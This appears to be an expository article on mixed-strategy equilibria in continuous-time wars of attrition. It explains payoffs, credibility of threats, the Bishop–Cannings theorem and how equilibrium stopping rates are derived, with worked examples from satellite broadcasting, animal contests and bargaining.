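# Mixed-strategy equilibria in continuous-time wars of attrition

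## What is a war of attrition in continuous time?

A war of attrition is a game of timing between two players who want the same prize. The longer the contest lasts, the lower both players' payoffs. Either player can stop at any moment, and the first to stop leaves the prize to the other. The model comes from biology, where it describes contests that animals settle by displaying at each other rather than by fighting. Economists have since applied it to price wars, strikes and lobbying.

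Competition in British satellite television provides an example. Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television went on the air in February 1989, while a rival, British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB), was still preparing its service. The Christian Science Monitor's *British Rivals Fight 'Star Wars'* (1990) put Sky's losses at 5 million dollars a week and reported that Murdoch was ready to sustain losses for five years. By late 1990, according to Tekkiepix's undated history, *BSB how to blow a billion*, Sky was losing £2 million a week and BSB four times as much. If the market had room for only one broadcaster, each had a reason to hold on for as long as it thought the other might soon leave, though every week of holding on cost them both money. Kruger (1991), in *Simonds-Gooding's Brief Orbit*, reported that BSB's losses had passed £1 billion by the time its shareholders chose to merge with Sky. The merger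 was on equal terms, according to the Science Museum Group's *Sky Television*. The basic game leaves out this option and continues until one side gives up.

### Payoffs

Call the players 1 and 2, and write i for either of them. The first player to concede, or stop, ends the game and gives the prize to the other player. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, describe each player's payoffs with three functions of time. The leader payoff L_i(t) is what player i gets by conceding first at time t, the follower payoff F_i(t) is what player i gets if the opponent concedes first at time t, and S_i(t) is what player i gets if both concede at time t. The player who concedes first is called the leader, despite losing the prize, because the leader in a timing game is whoever moves first, and the only possible move in this game is to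 concede.

Three assumptions make such a game a war of attrition:

- F_i(t) > L_i(t): following beats leading, at every date after the start.
- F_i(t) > S_i(t): following beats a tie.
- L_i(t) falls as t rises: a player who is going to concede first does better to concede early.

The gap F_i(t) − L_i(t) is the prize, which is what player i gains if the opponent concedes now. A player therefore wants to wait if they expect the opponent to leave in a moment, and to leave now if they expect the opponent to stay. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson do not require the follower payoff to fall with time, and they let the two players have quite different payoff functions.

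The third assumption excludes races. Hendricks and his co-authors mention a model of firms adopting a new technology in which the payoff to moving first is initially higher than the payoff to moving second, and rises the longer the firm waits. In that phase, each firm wants to adopt just before the other. The contest becomes a war of attrition only later, once the payoff to moving first has started to fall and is below the payoff to moving second.

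Most of the theory can be seen in a linear version, in which player i values the prize at v_i and pays c_i per unit of time:

L_i(t) = −c_i t

F_i(t) = v_i − c_i t

A firm competes for a prize worth v = £100 million and spends c = £2 million per week. If it concedes after ten weeks, its payoff is −£20 million. If its rival concedes then, its payoff is £80 million. Winning is still worth £100 million more than conceding, as it was in week zero, because the firm has spent the £20 million either way. If the players split the prize after a tie, a tie in week ten is worth 50 − 20 = £30 million, which is less than the payoff from following, as the second assumption requires.

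Conceding at once gives a payoff of zero, so v_i must measure how much better winning is than losing, not the prize's total value. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gives the example of two birds that want the same territory. The loser will breed elsewhere, probably somewhere worse, so the value of winning is the difference in expected offspring between the two places.

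Myatt (2005) observes in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* that only the ratio v_i/c_i affects behaviour. For the firm above, the ratio is 50, meaning that the prize is worth 50 weeks of waiting. Doubling both the prize and the weekly loss makes the firm neither stronger nor weaker. Based on Tekkiepix's figures, if Sky and BSB had valued the market equally, BSB's ratio would have been a quarter of Sky's.

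Waiting can hurt the players even when they spend nothing. In Myatt's example, there are two awards, a large one worth A and a small one worth B, which the players receive only when one of them accepts the small one. With a discount rate δ, the payoffs are L(t) = Be^(−δt) and F(t) = Ae^(−δt). Delay hurts because both awards arrive later. The prize, (A − B)e^(−δt), also shrinks over time, whereas in the linear version it stays constant.

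### Strategies, chance and equilibrium

A pure strategy is a single date on which a player plans to concede if the other side is still there, such as week ten. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over dates, G_i(t), where G_i(t) is the probability that player i plans to concede at t or earlier. For example, a manager who rolls a die every Monday and concedes on a six is playing a mixed strategy.

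A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, starts with the simplest kind, in which one player concedes immediately and the other never concedes. With the numbers used above for both players, the one who concedes gets zero, and would get −2t by holding out for t weeks against an opponent who never concedes. The other collects 100 at no cost and cannot do better. This is a pure-strategy equilibrium because neither player randomises; in a mixed-strategy equilibrium, at least one does.

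The natural way to describe a player who randomises over time is by a stopping rate, the probability per unit of time that the player concedes, given that the game is still going. Statisticians call this a hazard rate, and it equals g_i(t)/(1 − G_i(t)), where g_i is the density of G_i. The manager with the die, for example, has a one-in-six chance of conceding on any Monday that arrives with the contest unresolved. At the start, however, the chance that the manager's date will be the fourth Monday is only about one in ten, because a six will often have come up earlier.

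Now let the rolls come more often, with a smaller chance of stopping at each, so that the chance per week stays about the same. In the limit the player has a constant stopping rate λ and the concession date follows the exponential distribution:

G(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

The average concession date is 1/λ. In the running example, the equilibrium rate turns out to be λ = c/v = 0.02 per week, which gives an average of 50 weeks. Half of such players would have conceded by week 35, but about one in seven would still be holding on after week 100. The distribution is memoryless, so the opponent cannot use how long a player has lasted to predict how much longer that player will last. A player who has already lasted 100 weeks will on average last 50 more, the same as one who has just begun.

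Maynard Smith interpreted mixed strategies in animals in two ways. Either each individual varies its persistence from contest to contest, or each has a fixed persistence and these types occur in the population in the equilibrium proportions. An individual that meets a stranger faces the same odds in both cases.

A mixed strategy can also be read as representing a player's uncertainty about its rival. Under complete information, both players know both prizes and both costs, but not the date that the other's randomising will produce. Sky's managers might know exactly what BSB was losing each week and still be unable to say when it would stop. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, study the alternative, in which each contestant knows only its own valuation (how hungry it is, for instance). Each then picks a definite date based on its valuation, and the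 date looks random to an opponent who cannot observe that valuation. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, note a result of Milgrom and Weber that, for equal players, the symmetric equilibrium of the private-information game converges on the mixed one as the private differences shrink to zero. Using a mixed strategy in the model therefore does not require believing that managers randomise, since small differences that the rival cannot see would produce much the same pattern of dates.

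### Why time is continuous

Real decisions often come at intervals, such as at board meetings or quarterly results, and the game can be modelled that way, but the analyst must then specify who gets the market if both firms concede at once. If each of two firms concedes with probability 2 per cent in any week, both concede in the same week with probability 1 in 2,500. If they decide daily at the same weekly rate, such ties become about seven times rarer. In continuous time ties vanish, except possibly at the very start, where a player may concede with positive probability (a mass at time zero). Even there, Hendricks and his co-authors show that at most one player does so in equilibrium, since the other would gain by waiting an instant. They also point out that the equilibria of discrete-time versions are particularly sensitive to the treatment of ties. Continuous time removes that detail and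 replaces a long chain of period-by-period conditions with a differential equation.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson report that when the game can go on for ever, the equilibria in which both players randomise are essentially the same in continuous and discrete time. With a fixed final date, discrete time generally allows at most one such equilibrium, but in continuous time, if one exists, there is a continuum of them, which differ in how likely one of the players is to concede at the very start.

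### The same game as an auction

Dividing each player's payoffs in the linear game by c_i changes no decision. Payoffs are then measured in weeks, so the prize is worth v_i/c_i to player i, and each player loses 1 for every week the contest lasts. If each player submits a planned concession date on a slip of paper, the player with the later date wins. The earlier date is subtracted from both players' payoffs because the contest ends then. If the prize is worth 50 weeks to each player and the slips read 10 and 30, the loser gets −10 and the winner gets 50 − 10 = 40.

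This is a second-price all-pay auction. Unlike in an ordinary auction, the losers pay their bids too, and the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Krishna and Morgan (1997) remark in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* that "second-price all-pay auction" would perhaps be the better name for the war of attrition. In the first-price form the winner pays the winning bid, so the slip reading 30 would cost 30 and leave a gain of only 20. Which form applies depends on whether the players can see each other. A firm that sees its rival leave can stop spending that day, but one that has to commit its whole budget before seeing what its rival does is in a first-price all-pay auction.

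Under this payment rule, the winner's payment does not depend on the winner's own bid, so a player loses nothing by planning to stay for ever if the opponent leaves at once. This is why the extreme strategies in Levin's notes form an equilibrium. A small change to the rule can remove that equilibrium. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) adds a preparation cost that rises with the date a player plans for, as when a company has to build up inventory or secure a credit line before a price war. The game then has a single equilibrium, which approaches the mixed-strategy equilibrium of the classic game as the preparation cost goes to zero.

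The auction comparison is imperfect because a sealed bid binds the bidder, whereas a firm that is losing money can reconsider its plan the next week. Hendricks and his co-authors therefore also work out which equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that each player's plan remains optimal from every date the game might reach.

### Where the model comes from

Maynard Smith's 1974 paper uses the name "displays" for these contests, which are settled without physical contact and won by whoever continues longer. He looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a rare mutant playing differently cannot displace once the whole population has adopted it. No fixed persistence time is stable in this sense, but drawing the time from an exponential distribution is, with an average cost equal to the value of winning. The name "war of attrition" had appeared in print by 1977, in a paper by Norman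 and colleagues.

The original argument had gaps, which Maynard Smith mentioned to the mathematician Chris Cannings although they did not much trouble him, according to Bishop, Broom and Southwell (2019) in *Chris Cannings*. Cannings and his student Tim Bishop solved the problem in full in 1976. Two years later they let both the reward and the cost be general functions of how long the contest lasts, and found that under reasonable conditions there is either one evolutionarily stable strategy or none. They still assumed that the two contestants were identical, which fits members of one species better than it fits the broadcasters Sky and BSB.

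By the early 1980s, economists were using the game to model price wars, bargaining and exit from declining industries, mostly with specific payoff formulas. In 1988, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson allowed any payoffs that meet the assumptions above, whether or not they are equal for the two players, and characterised all the Nash equilibrium outcomes. In their model, both players know in advance how payoffs will change over time. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022) let payoffs move at random in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*. Recent papers use the two-player game as a building block. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) uses it to model linked negotiations, and *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) uses it to model conflicts in which holding out carries a growing risk of disaster.

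## Why can the players not simply fix a date to stop?

If two firms each fix a stopping date before the contest begins and keep to it, no pair of dates after time zero is an equilibrium in the linear game. In the running example, the prize is £100 million and each firm pays £2 million a week to stay in. If the dates are weeks 10 and 30, the firm that stops in week 10 loses £20 million, but it could have lost nothing by conceding at the start. If both dates are week 10, each firm gets £30 million from the tie, but either could get £80 million by waiting a moment longer. A tie at time zero fails for the same reason.

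That leaves the kind of equilibrium in Levin's notes, in which one player concedes at once and the other stays. The one who stays does not have to plan on staying for ever. For the player who concedes, the only alternative worth considering is to outlast the rival's date t_j and collect v_i − c_i t_j, which is no better than zero when

t_j ≥ v_i/c_i

With these numbers, the rival must plan to hold out for at least 50 weeks. If it planned to hold out for only 30, the other firm would wait, pay £60 million and win £100 million.

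Either player can be the one to leave, because a threat to stay works if outlasting it would cost the other player at least the value of the market. Sky was losing £2 million a week and BSB £8 million, and we can suppose for illustration that each valued the market at £400 million. In one equilibrium, BSB leaves at once because Sky plans to stay for at least 50 weeks, which would cost Sky £100 million. In another, Sky leaves at once because BSB plans to stay for at least 200 weeks. Staying that long would cost BSB £1.6 billion, four times what it stands to win, but BSB never has to pay this because Sky leaves at the start.

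Nobody waits in either equilibrium, so, as Levin points out, the players waste nothing on fighting. These equilibria therefore cannot explain why real contests drag on. In *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023) make a similar complaint about games with random payoffs, where pure-strategy equilibria give an empirical researcher little to test.

### When is the threat credible?

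Unlike Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection requires that BSB would really stay for 200 weeks if Sky failed to leave, because it applies even to dates that the players never expect to reach. To apply this requirement to games with random payoffs, *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) treats every possible stopping time as the start of a new game in which nobody has yet stopped.

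A threat to hold out until a fixed date fails this test. Suppose firm 1 concedes at once because firm 2 plans to stay until week 60. If firm 1 is still there after week 10, fewer than 50 weeks remain, and firm 1 does better by waiting for firm 2 to leave. Firm 2 can work this out, so it has no reason to keep paying until week 60 and would concede soon after week 10. But then firm 1 should wait from the start. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson likewise note that a threat to move at a set later date is not subgame perfect.

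A threat never to concede can be credible. Suppose that, at every date, firm 2 plans to stay and firm 1 plans to concede immediately. If the game nevertheless reaches week 150, firm 2 has spent £300 million, but it cannot recover that money and it expects to win the prize in the next moment, so staying is optimal. Conceding is optimal for firm 1 because it expects firm 2 to stay forever. In continuous time, firm 2 can even concede at a positive rate, provided that the rate is too low to make waiting worthwhile for firm 1.

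This argument relies on the game having no end. Suppose a regulator will divide the market in week 40 if both firms are still there, giving firm 1 a share worth £20 million and firm 2 a share worth £40 million. Waiting still costs each firm £2 million a week. Firm 2 would rather wait for the regulator than concede once 20 weeks or fewer remain, so it is certain to stay from week 20. Firm 1 reaches that point only in week 30. In week 20 it would have to pay £40 million to collect £20 million, so it would concede. Firm 2 therefore knows that it can win by week 20 for at most £40 million, so it stays from the beginning and firm 1 concedes at time zero. The opposite outcome, in which firm 2 concedes at once, is still a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on firm 1 staying between weeks 20 and 30, when it would rather concede.

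Hendricks and his co-authors give the general condition for games with a final date in which the players cannot fall back on randomising. Immediate concession by player i is subgame perfect if i prefers it to waiting for the end, and if the opponent would also rather wait for the end than concede at every date when i would. A player cannot credibly threaten to outlast an opponent who will become willing to wait for the end first.

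Shrinking markets have the same structure. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's *Exit* (1985) finds a single perfect equilibrium for a declining industry whose firms have equal unit costs but different market shares. Their later paper, *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (1990), restates the result as the largest firms leaving first. A small firm can stay profitable on its own after demand has become too low for a large one, so the large firm cannot credibly threaten to outlast it. Economies of scale can reverse the order, but in Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples the large firm needs a surprisingly big cost advantage.

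Nalebuff and Riley question the threat even when the game has no end. They argue in a footnote that if a contestant from the passive side stays and fights, the aggressive contestant no longer has an interest in carrying out the threat. Their contestants have private valuations, so the aggressive side's best response depends on how it interprets the resistance. It should stay if it thinks the opponent has slipped and will correct the mistake in a moment, but it may do better to leave if it thinks the opponent values the prize highly. With complete information there is no hidden valuation to learn about, so it is easier to defend treating the resistance as a slip. Firm 2 must then still expect an immediate surrender after 150 weeks without one.

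When payoffs move at random, more equilibria have a credibility problem. Such wars of attrition always have a Nash equilibrium, but according to *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (2024), the equilibria that earlier papers constructed typically rely on a threat that a player would not carry out.

### Players with nothing to tell them apart

The two pure-strategy equilibria also require the players to know which of them will concede. Sky and BSB can be told apart by name, so both could in principle understand that BSB will concede. Two animals from the same population with no visible difference between them have no basis for such an understanding, so both follow the same rule. If that rule is to stop at a fixed date, they tie, which is never an equilibrium.

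In Maynard Smith's population setting, a mutant that waits slightly longer can invade any fixed waiting time, even one that costs more than the prize is worth. If everyone waits 60 weeks, each contestant gets 50 − 120 = −£70 million. A mutant that waits a moment longer than 60 weeks gets −£20 million, and one that concedes at once gets zero.

The difference between the players need not affect their payoffs. Nalebuff and Riley mention age and colour as differences that could lead one group to fight hard and the other to give way. Ownership of a territory is another such difference. Bishop and colleagues describe two stable conventions for these contests, one in which the owner stays longer and one in which the owner retreats when challenged. The first is much more common in nature, but examples of the second exist.

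Even with a visible difference, evolution may not preserve a threat never to give up. If the passive group always concedes at once, an aggressive animal that would have given up after an hour does just as well as one that would never have given up, because no opponent holds out against either. Nalebuff and Riley conclude that this extreme equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable.

### What a mixed equilibrium must look like

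Players who cannot agree on who will leave can still reach an equilibrium by randomising when they concede, but Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson prove a series of lemmas that exclude most distributions of concession dates. We can show how the proofs work using the linear game without a deadline, assuming that neither firm is certain to concede at time zero.

**Neither firm concedes at any particular date after time zero with positive probability.** Suppose that firm 1 concedes at exactly week 10 with probability 10 per cent. If firm 2 is still there shortly before week 10, staying until just after it gives firm 2 at least a 10 per cent chance of winning £100 million, which is worth at least £10 million. Waiting costs £2 million a week, so firm 2 will not concede in the five weeks before week 10. It will not concede at exactly week 10 either, because it would risk a tie. Firm 1 would therefore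 pay about £10 million between weeks 5 and 10 with no chance of winning. It would do better to leave just after week 5, so it would not choose week 10. The argument does not apply at time zero, because firm 1 has no earlier date to switch to.

**The dates on which a firm might concede have no gaps.** Suppose that firm 1 might concede before week 10 or after week 20, but never in between. Firm 2 gains nothing by waiting through those weeks, so it would concede at week 10 rather than at week 15. It would not concede just after week 20 either. Since no single date has positive probability, firm 1 is very unlikely to leave in the first moments after week 20, and that small chance is not worth the cost of ten weeks of waiting. Firm 2's gap must therefore last longer than firm 1's. Swapping the firms in this argument shows that firm 1's gap must last longer than firm 2's, which is a contradiction.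 The contradiction disappears only if the gap never ends, but then both firms would keep paying forever with no hope of the prize.

A deadline changes this last step. If the regulator in the earlier example offered each firm £20 million in week 40, both could randomise until week 30 and then wait for the payment. This gap, in which neither firm quits, is possible because it lasts until the end of the game.

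**Neither player is certain to drop out by some later date.** Levin considers a player who fights for a while but is sure to drop out by a time T, perhaps because money will run out. Suppose T is week 100 and fighting for 50 weeks costs no more than the prize is worth. From week 50 onwards the rival will not concede, because it is worth waiting for a certain win. The first player then gains nothing by staying past week 50, so it is certain to drop out by then. By the same reasoning, the rival will not concede from week 0 onwards, so the first player should drop out at once.

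In equilibrium, at most one player concedes at time zero with positive probability. If both did, either could gain by waiting an instant, because a tie splits the prize. For example, if each firm conceded at the start with probability 20 per cent, waiting an instant would gain a firm £10 million on average, since it would have a 20 per cent chance of winning the £50 million that it would give up in a tie.

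Both players' dates must therefore spread smoothly over all the time after zero, and one player may also concede at time zero with some probability. Hendricks and his co-authors show that this probability can take any value below one, and that each value gives a different equilibrium. Thomas (2021), in *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information*, sets out similar steps in a few lines but goes too far in concluding that neither player can have a positive probability of conceding at time zero, so that only one mixed equilibrium exists.

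Every mixed equilibrium in the model is subgame perfect, so the mixed equilibria avoid the credibility problem of the pure ones. The game reaches every date with positive probability, so a plan that was not optimal from some date onwards would lower the player's expected payoff at the start.

### What randomising equalises

A player will randomise over several dates only if all of them are equally good. If week 10 gave a higher expected payoff than week 20, the player would never choose week 20. In terms of the opponent's distribution of dates, G_j, player i's indifference condition is

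∫₀ᵗ F_i(x) dG_j(x) + (1 − G_j(t)) L_i(t) = u_i

for every date t that player i might use. The integral covers the cases in which the opponent concedes first and player i gets the follower payoff. The other term covers the cases in which the opponent is still there at t and player i gets the leader payoff. The sum must come to the same number u_i whatever the date.

The table shows this for the running example, in which the opponent concedes at the equilibrium rate of 2 per cent a week and has zero probability of conceding at time zero.

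| Planned date | Chance of winning | Expected winnings | Expected cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 0% | £0m | £0m | £0m |
| Week 10 | 18% | £18m | £18m | £0m |
| Week 50 | 63% | £63m | £63m | £0m |
| Week 100 | 86% | £86m | £86m | £0m |

A firm that plans to stay longer wins more often but spends more, and on average the two effects cancel. A firm that plans to stay for 100 weeks may still win £100 million in the first few days, or it may lose £200 million.

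The condition for player i contains i's payoffs and the opponent's distribution, so the opponent's randomising makes player i indifferent, and vice versa. If firm 2 conceded at 3 per cent a week, firm 1 would expect to gain £3 million a week by waiting, pay £2 million, and never concede. If firm 2 conceded at 1 per cent a week, firm 1 would leave at once. Firm 1 is indifferent at 2 per cent, but firm 2 gains nothing by choosing that rate, since all dates for conceding are equally good for it. Mixed equilibria have long caused unease because each player has to randomise in exactly the right way but has no positive reason to do so.

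When both players randomise in equilibrium, each is indifferent among the dates it might choose, but their expected payoffs can differ. Suppose two identical firms each concede at a rate of 2 per cent a week, except that firm 1 also concedes at time zero with probability 20 per cent. Firm 1's expected payoff is zero whichever date it chooses. Firm 2's is £20 million for any date after time zero, because it has a 20 per cent chance of winning £100 million immediately and breaks even on average after that.

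Payoffs can also differ when neither player has mass at zero, because each player then gets L_i(0), the payoff from conceding at the start. If one firm could sell its equipment for £30 million on leaving and the other for £10 million, those would be their equilibrium payoffs.

### The Bishop–Cannings theorem

Bishop and Cannings found the evolutionary form of this condition while working on the war of attrition. Write E[q, p] for the expected payoff to an animal that uses strategy q against one that uses p, and call the pure strategies that p uses with positive probability its support. For a continuous choice such as a waiting time, the support is the range of times over which p spreads its probability. If p is evolutionarily stable, then

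E[t, p] = E[p, p]

for every pure strategy t in the support of p. Every waiting time that occurs in a stable population earns the same against that population.

Authors disagree about which result to call the Bishop–Cannings theorem. Bishop and colleagues list the equal-payoff result as the first of three theorems and report that the second is widely known by that name. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) use the name for the equal-payoff result, which they state for any two-player Nash equilibrium, with a separate equation for each player. The separate equations make it clear that the theorem equates payoffs within each player's support, not between the players.

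The second theorem is that an evolutionarily stable strategy p rules out any other stable strategy built only from pure strategies that do as well against p as p itself does. *MA3662 Lecture 16*, a set of university notes, states this for games with finitely many pure strategies, and Bishop and colleagues add that it also holds for a continuous range, such as waiting times. In Maynard Smith's game, every waiting time does equally well against the exponential distribution, so that distribution is the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

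Equal payoffs are not enough for stability, because a mutant with a fixed waiting time does as well against the population as everyone else. Such a mutant fails to spread because it does worse against other mutants than the rest of the population does. In the running example, two mutants that always wait exactly 50 weeks tie and get 50 − 100 = −£50 million each. A player that draws its waiting time from the exponential distribution loses only about £26 million on average against such a mutant. As the mutants become more common, they meet each other more often and do worse on average than the rest of the population.

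This pushes a population's behaviour back towards the right distribution, a force that two firms in a Nash equilibrium lack. But it depends on the contestants having no distinct roles. Once they can tell owner from intruder, a mutant that changes only its behaviour as an owner never meets another owner, so the penalty disappears. Bishop and colleagues report that Selten proved that only pure strategies can be evolutionarily stable in a wide class of such asymmetric games.

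## How is the equilibrium stopping rate derived?

In the running example, each firm concedes at a rate of 2 per cent a week because that rate leaves its rival indifferent between all concession dates. The same reasoning gives the rate for other payoffs. The quick method compares conceding now with conceding a moment later. A longer calculation starts from the expected payoff of a whole plan and gives both the rate and the distribution of concession dates.

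### Waiting a moment longer

Suppose both players are still in the game at time t, and player i is choosing between conceding now and waiting for a short interval dt. During that interval, the leader payoff falls from L_i(t) to L_i(t + dt), so waiting costs player i about −L_i′(t) dt. (The slope L_i′ is negative, which makes this a positive number.) In return, player j may concede during the interval. If j's stopping rate is λ_j(t), this happens with probability λ_j(t) dt, and player i then gains the prize. Player i is indifferent if the cost equals the expected gain:

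−L_i′(t) dt = λ_j(t) (F_i(t) − L_i(t)) dt

Dividing both sides by dt and by the prize gives

λ_j(t) = −L_i′(t) / (F_i(t) − L_i(t))

Player j's stopping rate is therefore player i's cost of waiting per unit of time, divided by player i's prize. Levin derives the linear version this way, and Kreps and Wilson (1982) use the same comparison in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* for a contest between a monopolist and a firm entering its market. The comparison omits the chance that player j concedes partway through the interval, when player i has incurred only part of the cost. That correction is proportional to dt², so it disappears as dt shrinks to zero. If payoffs move randomly, the cost of waiting becomes an expected cost.

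In the linear game, money already spent does not affect the rate, because it leaves the prize unchanged. The slope of the follower payoff does not matter either, because player i can still concede at t + dt. The choice therefore depends on what winning is worth now, not on how that value will change later.

### From the rate to the distribution

The longer derivation starts from the indifference condition:

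∫₀ᵗ F_i(x) dG_j(x) + (1 − G_j(t)) L_i(t) = u_i

The right-hand side is constant, so the derivative of the left-hand side is zero:

F_i(t) g_j(t) + (1 − G_j(t)) L_i′(t) − g_j(t) L_i(t) = 0

If player i plans to concede slightly later than t, there are a few more cases in which player j concedes first. In each of these, player i gets F_i(t) instead of L_i(t). In all the remaining cases, player i still concedes first, but slightly later, and gets slightly less. Player i is indifferent between these dates in equilibrium, so the expected gain equals the expected loss. Dividing both by 1 − G_j(t) and rearranging gives the same formula as before, since g_j/(1 − G_j) is player j's stopping rate.

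The stopping rate is also the speed at which the logarithm of 1 − G_j falls. Integrating from time zero, where G_j(0) = q_j is player j's mass at time zero, gives the whole distribution:

G_j(t) = 1 − (1 − q_j) exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ_j(s) ds)

The condition compares only dates after the start, so it does not determine q_j. A higher q_j raises player i's payoff by the same amount at every later date. Letting t approach zero from above in the indifference condition shows by how much:

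u_i = L_i(0) + q_j (F_i(0) − L_i(0))

Thomas works out the case in which winning always adds the same amount v_i, while the cost of waiting can vary over time. If C_i(t) is what player i has paid by time t and q_j is zero, the distribution becomes

G_j(t) = 1 − exp(−C_i(t)/v_i)

The probability that player j has not yet conceded depends only on how much player i has paid so far, as a fraction of the prize. Player j has a 37 per cent chance of lasting until player i has paid the full value of the prize, whether the payments came evenly or mostly at the end. If two identical firms each lose £2 million a week in summer and £4 million a week in winter, and the prize is £100 million, both concede at 2 per cent a week in summer and 4 per cent in winter. The leader payoff L_i then has a kink, and therefore no slope, where the seasons change. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson avoid this difficulty by integrating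 with respect to L_i, which requires only that L_i fall continuously.

Player j is certain to concede eventually only if the integral of the rate grows without limit. Thomas adds this as an assumption, and it can fail if the prize grows fast enough. Suppose the prize in the running example grew by 2 per cent a week while the weekly cost stayed at £2 million. The integral would never exceed 1, so a player following the formula would have a 37 per cent chance of never conceding. That cannot be an equilibrium, because a player who never concedes would then risk paying £2 million a week for ever.

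### Constant costs

With linear payoffs, L_i′(t) = −c_i and player i's prize is v_i, so player j concedes at the constant rate c_i/v_i. For two identical players with v = 10 and c = 1 per week, the rate is 0.1 per week. If neither player concedes with positive probability at time zero, the probability that a given player's chosen concession time is at most t weeks is G(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10).

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose one player plans to concede at t. That player wins if the other's date is earlier, which has probability 1 − e^(−t/10), so the expected winnings are 10(1 − e^(−t/10)). The player also pays 1 for each week that the contest lasts. The opponent is still there at week x with probability e^(−x/10), so the expected number of weeks is

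∫₀ᵗ e^(−x/10) dx = 10(1 − e^(−t/10))

The expected cost equals the expected winnings for any t, so the expected payoff is zero at every date. For example, a player who plans to concede in week 10 has a 63 per cent chance of winning. Contests the player wins last 4.2 weeks on average, leaving an average gain of 5.8. The other 37 per cent of the time, the player pays 10 and gets nothing. Weighted by these probabilities, the gain and the loss are each about 3.7.

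The rate is constant only because the prize is. Thomas mentions a variant in which the winner pays only part of the cost. In the extreme case, the winner pays nothing, so F(t) = 10 while L(t) = −t. The prize is then 10 + t, because winning also saves the player from paying for the weeks already fought. The stopping rate falls over time:

λ(t) = 1/(10 + t)

G(t) = 1 − 10/(10 + t)

A player following this distribution has a 9 per cent chance of still being in the contest after 100 weeks. If both players pay constant costs, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

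### Why the costs use up the prize

If neither of two identical players concedes at time zero with positive probability, each has an expected payoff of zero, the same as from conceding immediately. One of them wins a prize worth 10, so their payoffs sum to 10 minus their total spending. Since that sum must average zero, they spend 10 between them on average.

The average length of the contest confirms this. The contest ends when either player concedes, which happens at a combined rate of 0.2 per week, so it lasts five weeks on average. Two players each paying 1 a week for five weeks spend 10 in total, which is the value of the prize. Nalebuff and Riley describe Maynard Smith's equilibrium as one in which average time costs equal the value of the prize. That is true of the two players' combined costs and also of what each player plans to spend, since the average planned concession date is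 week 10. Each player actually spends only half of that on average, because the contest ends at the earlier of the two planned dates.

The players' expected payoffs do not depend on the size of the prize or the weekly cost. If the prize doubles to 20, each player concedes at half the rate, the contest lasts ten weeks on average, and the two players together spend an average of 20. If instead the weekly cost doubles to 2 and the prize stays at 10, the contest lasts two and a half weeks on average, and their combined spending still averages 10.

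These are averages over many contests. In 37 per cent of contests, the two players together spend more than 10. About one contest in seven lasts more than ten weeks, so even the winner spends more than the prize is worth.

If one player concedes at time zero with probability q > 0, the two players together spend less than the prize on average. The other player's expected payoff is 10q, so their combined spending averages 10(1 − q). With q = 0.2, they spend an average of 8. As q approaches 1, their average spending approaches zero, as in the pure-strategy equilibria.

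### Shares that lose value with time

In Myatt's example, delay is the only cost, and the player who concedes gets the small award B while the other gets the large award A. With a discount rate r, the leader payoff falls at the rate rBe^(−rt), and the prize is (A − B)e^(−rt). Both shrink at the same speed, so the discount factors cancel and the stopping rate is constant:

λ = rB/(A − B)

The numerator is the interest that a player gives up by not taking the small award now. If A is £60 million, B is £40 million and r is 10 per cent a year, waiting initially costs £4 million a year, and outlasting the other player gains an extra £20 million. Each player therefore concedes at a rate of 20 per cent a year. Five years later, both amounts are 39 per cent lower in present value, but their ratio is the same, so the concession rate is too.

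Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, apply this to two people dividing a sum of money who have made incompatible demands. A player who concedes accepts what the other's demand leaves. If both demand a share a greater than half, then A = a and B = 1 − a, so each concedes at the rate r(1 − a)/(2a − 1). Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives the short derivation for players with different demands and discount rates. Both works also allow for a small chance that a player is stubborn.

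With no stubborn players and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, higher demands lead to much longer disputes:

| Share each player demands | Stopping rate of each player | Average length of dispute | Value lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% a year | 2.5 years | 20% |
| 75% | 5% a year | 10 years | 50% |
| 90% | 1.25% a year | 40 years | 80% |

A higher demand slows concession in two ways. It leaves less for the player who concedes, so that player loses less by waiting another year, and it widens the gap between the payoffs from winning and conceding. The last column follows from indifference. Each player expects B, the payoff from conceding at once, so together they expect 2B of the A + B available, and delay destroys A − B on average. The players keep some of the surplus, unlike in the case with constant costs, because conceding at the start is worth B instead of zero.

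### A prize that runs out

In Kreps and Wilson's game, an established monopolist and an entrant contest a market until a fixed final date. The monopolist can fight the entrant or tolerate it, and the entrant can stay or withdraw. If one side gives in, the other benefits from the market for the remaining time, so the prize shrinks to zero as the final date approaches. With time τ remaining, the monopolist loses 1 per unit of time by fighting and would gain aτ if the entrant withdrew. The entrant must therefore withdraw at the rate 1/(aτ). The entrant loses 1 − b per unit of time during the fight and would gain bτ if the monopolist gave in, so the monopolist must give in at the rate (1 − b)/(bτ). Each side has some chance of being stubborn, and these are the rates its opponent expects after allowing for that chance.

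Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson consider the game without stubborn players, with time running from 0 to 1. For equal players with a cost c per unit of time and a prize k(1 − t), the formula gives

λ(t) = c / (k(1 − t))

G(t) = 1 − (1 − t)^(c/k)

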